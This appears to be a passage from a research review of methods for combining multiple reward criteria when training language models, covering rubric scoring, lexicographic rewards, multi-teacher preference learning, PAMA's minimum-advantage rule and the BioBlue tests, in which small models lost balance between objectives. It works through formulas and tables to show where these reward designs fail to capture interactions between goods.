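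*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) models relations between particular criteria. For example, a response that recommends the wrong drug shouldn't get credit for explaining the dose correctly. The method builds a graph of such dependencies for each rubric and uses it to adjust each criterion's score. This resembles adding interaction terms for chosen pairs, which requires identifying the pairs first.

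Some nonlinear rules don't create interactions between criteria. One common rule replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's estimated probability that the response meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a confident judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the result is nearly the same as with yes-or-no verdicts. Even with a different nonlinear function, transforming each criterion's score separately and then adding the results leaves the reward additively separable.

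Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method used to score exams because a sum of points can give the same reward to responses that meet quite different criteria. Their method treats the verdicts on the criteria as evidence about a single underlying quality, and estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. But in the standard logistic version of this model, the evidence is still a weighted sum of the verdicts, so better weights can break ties between responses but can't make one criterion's value depend on whether another is met.

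### A checklist with priorities

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a version of Qwen3-4B to write research proposals, using a reward it calls lexicographic. Its checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary ones, such as good writing. According to the printed formula, the reward counts all nine items when a proposal meets fewer than four primary ones, and only the primary items when it meets four or more.

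| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

This formula does not give priority to the primary items. A proposal that meets three of them and all the secondary ones scores 7, while a perfect proposal scores only 5. Meeting a fourth primary item lowers the score by three points, so the reward has introduced an unwanted exclusion. A weighted sum with 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would have ranked proposals correctly, because the four secondary items together are worth less than one primary item.

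The fault may have had little effect, because the model rarely reached the point where it applied. According to the judge used for testing, the model's first drafts met 1.45 of the five primary items on average. Its drafts revised after feedback met 3.17, compared with 2.68 for the original model. So for much of the training, the reward was probably a plain count of all nine items.

### Learning each objective separately

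A designer can also learn a separate reward for each objective and decide later how to combine them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward model from each of several teachers, who compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. For example, ordinary users can judge whether a robot grasped an object, while experts can judge whether the grip was stable. Adikari and colleagues argue that merging these judgements into one reward would dilute the experts' knowledge.

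LEMUR then trains a set of policies, each for a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and lets people choose among the policies. Because it relies on weighted sums, it can miss options like the relief drone's middle route. It also assumes that each teacher values a stretch of behaviour as the sum of its steps, so it cannot represent a teacher who values two steps only in combination. Adikari and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, including a moon lander and a robot arm closing a drawer, but not on language models. Of the methods they compared, LEMUR came closest to the results of an agent that knew the true rewards.

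In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) learn several rewards from a single judge, who may answer that two options are incomparable. Researchers usually discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that objectives conflict. In their model, the more the difference between two options varies from one objective to another, the more likely the judge is to call them incomparable. With two objectives and one reasonable choice of settings, if an option is 3 units better on both objectives, the judge prefers it 84 per cent of the time. If it is 3 units better on one and 3 units worse on the other, the judge calls the pair incomparable 94 per cent of the time.

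The paper is theoretical and proves that the learning problem is never convex for a model of this kind with two or more objectives, so a learning algorithm may settle on a poor solution. The extra answer also reveals conflicts between objectives but not interactions between goods. For example, a patient can say that taking both medicines is exactly as bad as taking neither, without finding the two options hard to compare.

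PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, changes how a language model learns from several reward models. For each objective, it uses the *advantage*, which measures how much better a choice was than expected. It replaces negative advantages with zero and then takes the weighted average that is closest to zero. Since no advantage is negative after this replacement, that average always equals the smallest advantage.

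| Advantage for a positive tone | Advantage for length | Equal weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PAMA therefore reinforces only choices that help with every objective. It applies the minimum rule to advantages instead of to finished responses. If the method does this word by word, as the formulas suggest, it can fail to reinforce complements that a model produces one after the other. For example, if a left shoe helps only with the first objective and a right shoe only with the second, each shoe's smallest advantage is zero, even though the pair helps with both objectives.

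He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA reaches a point where no small change would improve every objective at once. Many balances between the objectives meet that condition, including lopsided ones. They tested PAMA on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. In one test, the smallest model learned to write film reviews that were both positive and of the desired length. Over eight runs, PAMA earned higher rewards on both objectives than a fixed weighted sum did.

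### Language models that lose their balance

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model on a changed reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, instead gave already trained language models simple tasks that call for moderation or balance. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running each model through ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At each step, the model was given a short description of its situation, replied with one or two numbers, and was then shown its rewards.

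| Task | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes while leaving enough to regrow | One model took too few, the other too many |
| One target | Keep one bodily level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both often pushed one level far too high |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to ten units per step between two resources | Both often ended up collecting only one |

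The failures usually began after a period of good behaviour. In one trial of the diminishing-returns task, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its first five harvests fairly evenly. It then took 7 units of resource A and 3 of B, then 8 and 2, then 9 and 1. From the eleventh step to the last, it took 10 units of A and none of B at each step, and it finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If the value of each resource were the square root of its total, another unit of B would have been worth 2.6 times as much as another unit of A at that point.

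In a trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of one resource, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions until it reached 325 units per step. The level of that resource finished almost 11,000 above its target.

The models did clearly better on the diminishing-returns task when given an added sentence telling them to balance their totals, but they still sometimes failed. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini harvested 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on down to 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end.

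These examples give little indication of how common the failures were, because the paper shows selected runs and no overall scores. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, since runs go wrong at different times and can favour either resource. They add that some trials went well to the end. Both models were small ones from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

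Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the failures may come from training on rewards that are linear in each objective, which would train a model to treat pursuing one objective as good enough. They did not test this. A test would train two otherwise identical models, one with linear rewards and one with curved ones, and give both the same tasks. The rewards given during the tasks had the correct shape, with diminishing returns or a peak at the target. Even a plain sum of those rewards would have favoured balance, so the failures are not evidence that adding up rewards caused them.

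*BioBlue* also suggests that the models were imitating their own recent actions. This fits the harvests that changed by one unit at a time and the consumption that rose in steps of five, since both look like simple number sequences. The abstract of a later version favours this explanation but leaves open why the failures appear only when there are several objectives.

None of the four tasks involves goods that are worth more together, such as left and right shoes, the example Pihlakas and Kuriakose use. They planned to add such a task, but the later abstract lists the same four. If A and B had been left and right shoes, the last 922 units of A that Claude 3.5 Haiku collected would have been worth nothing.
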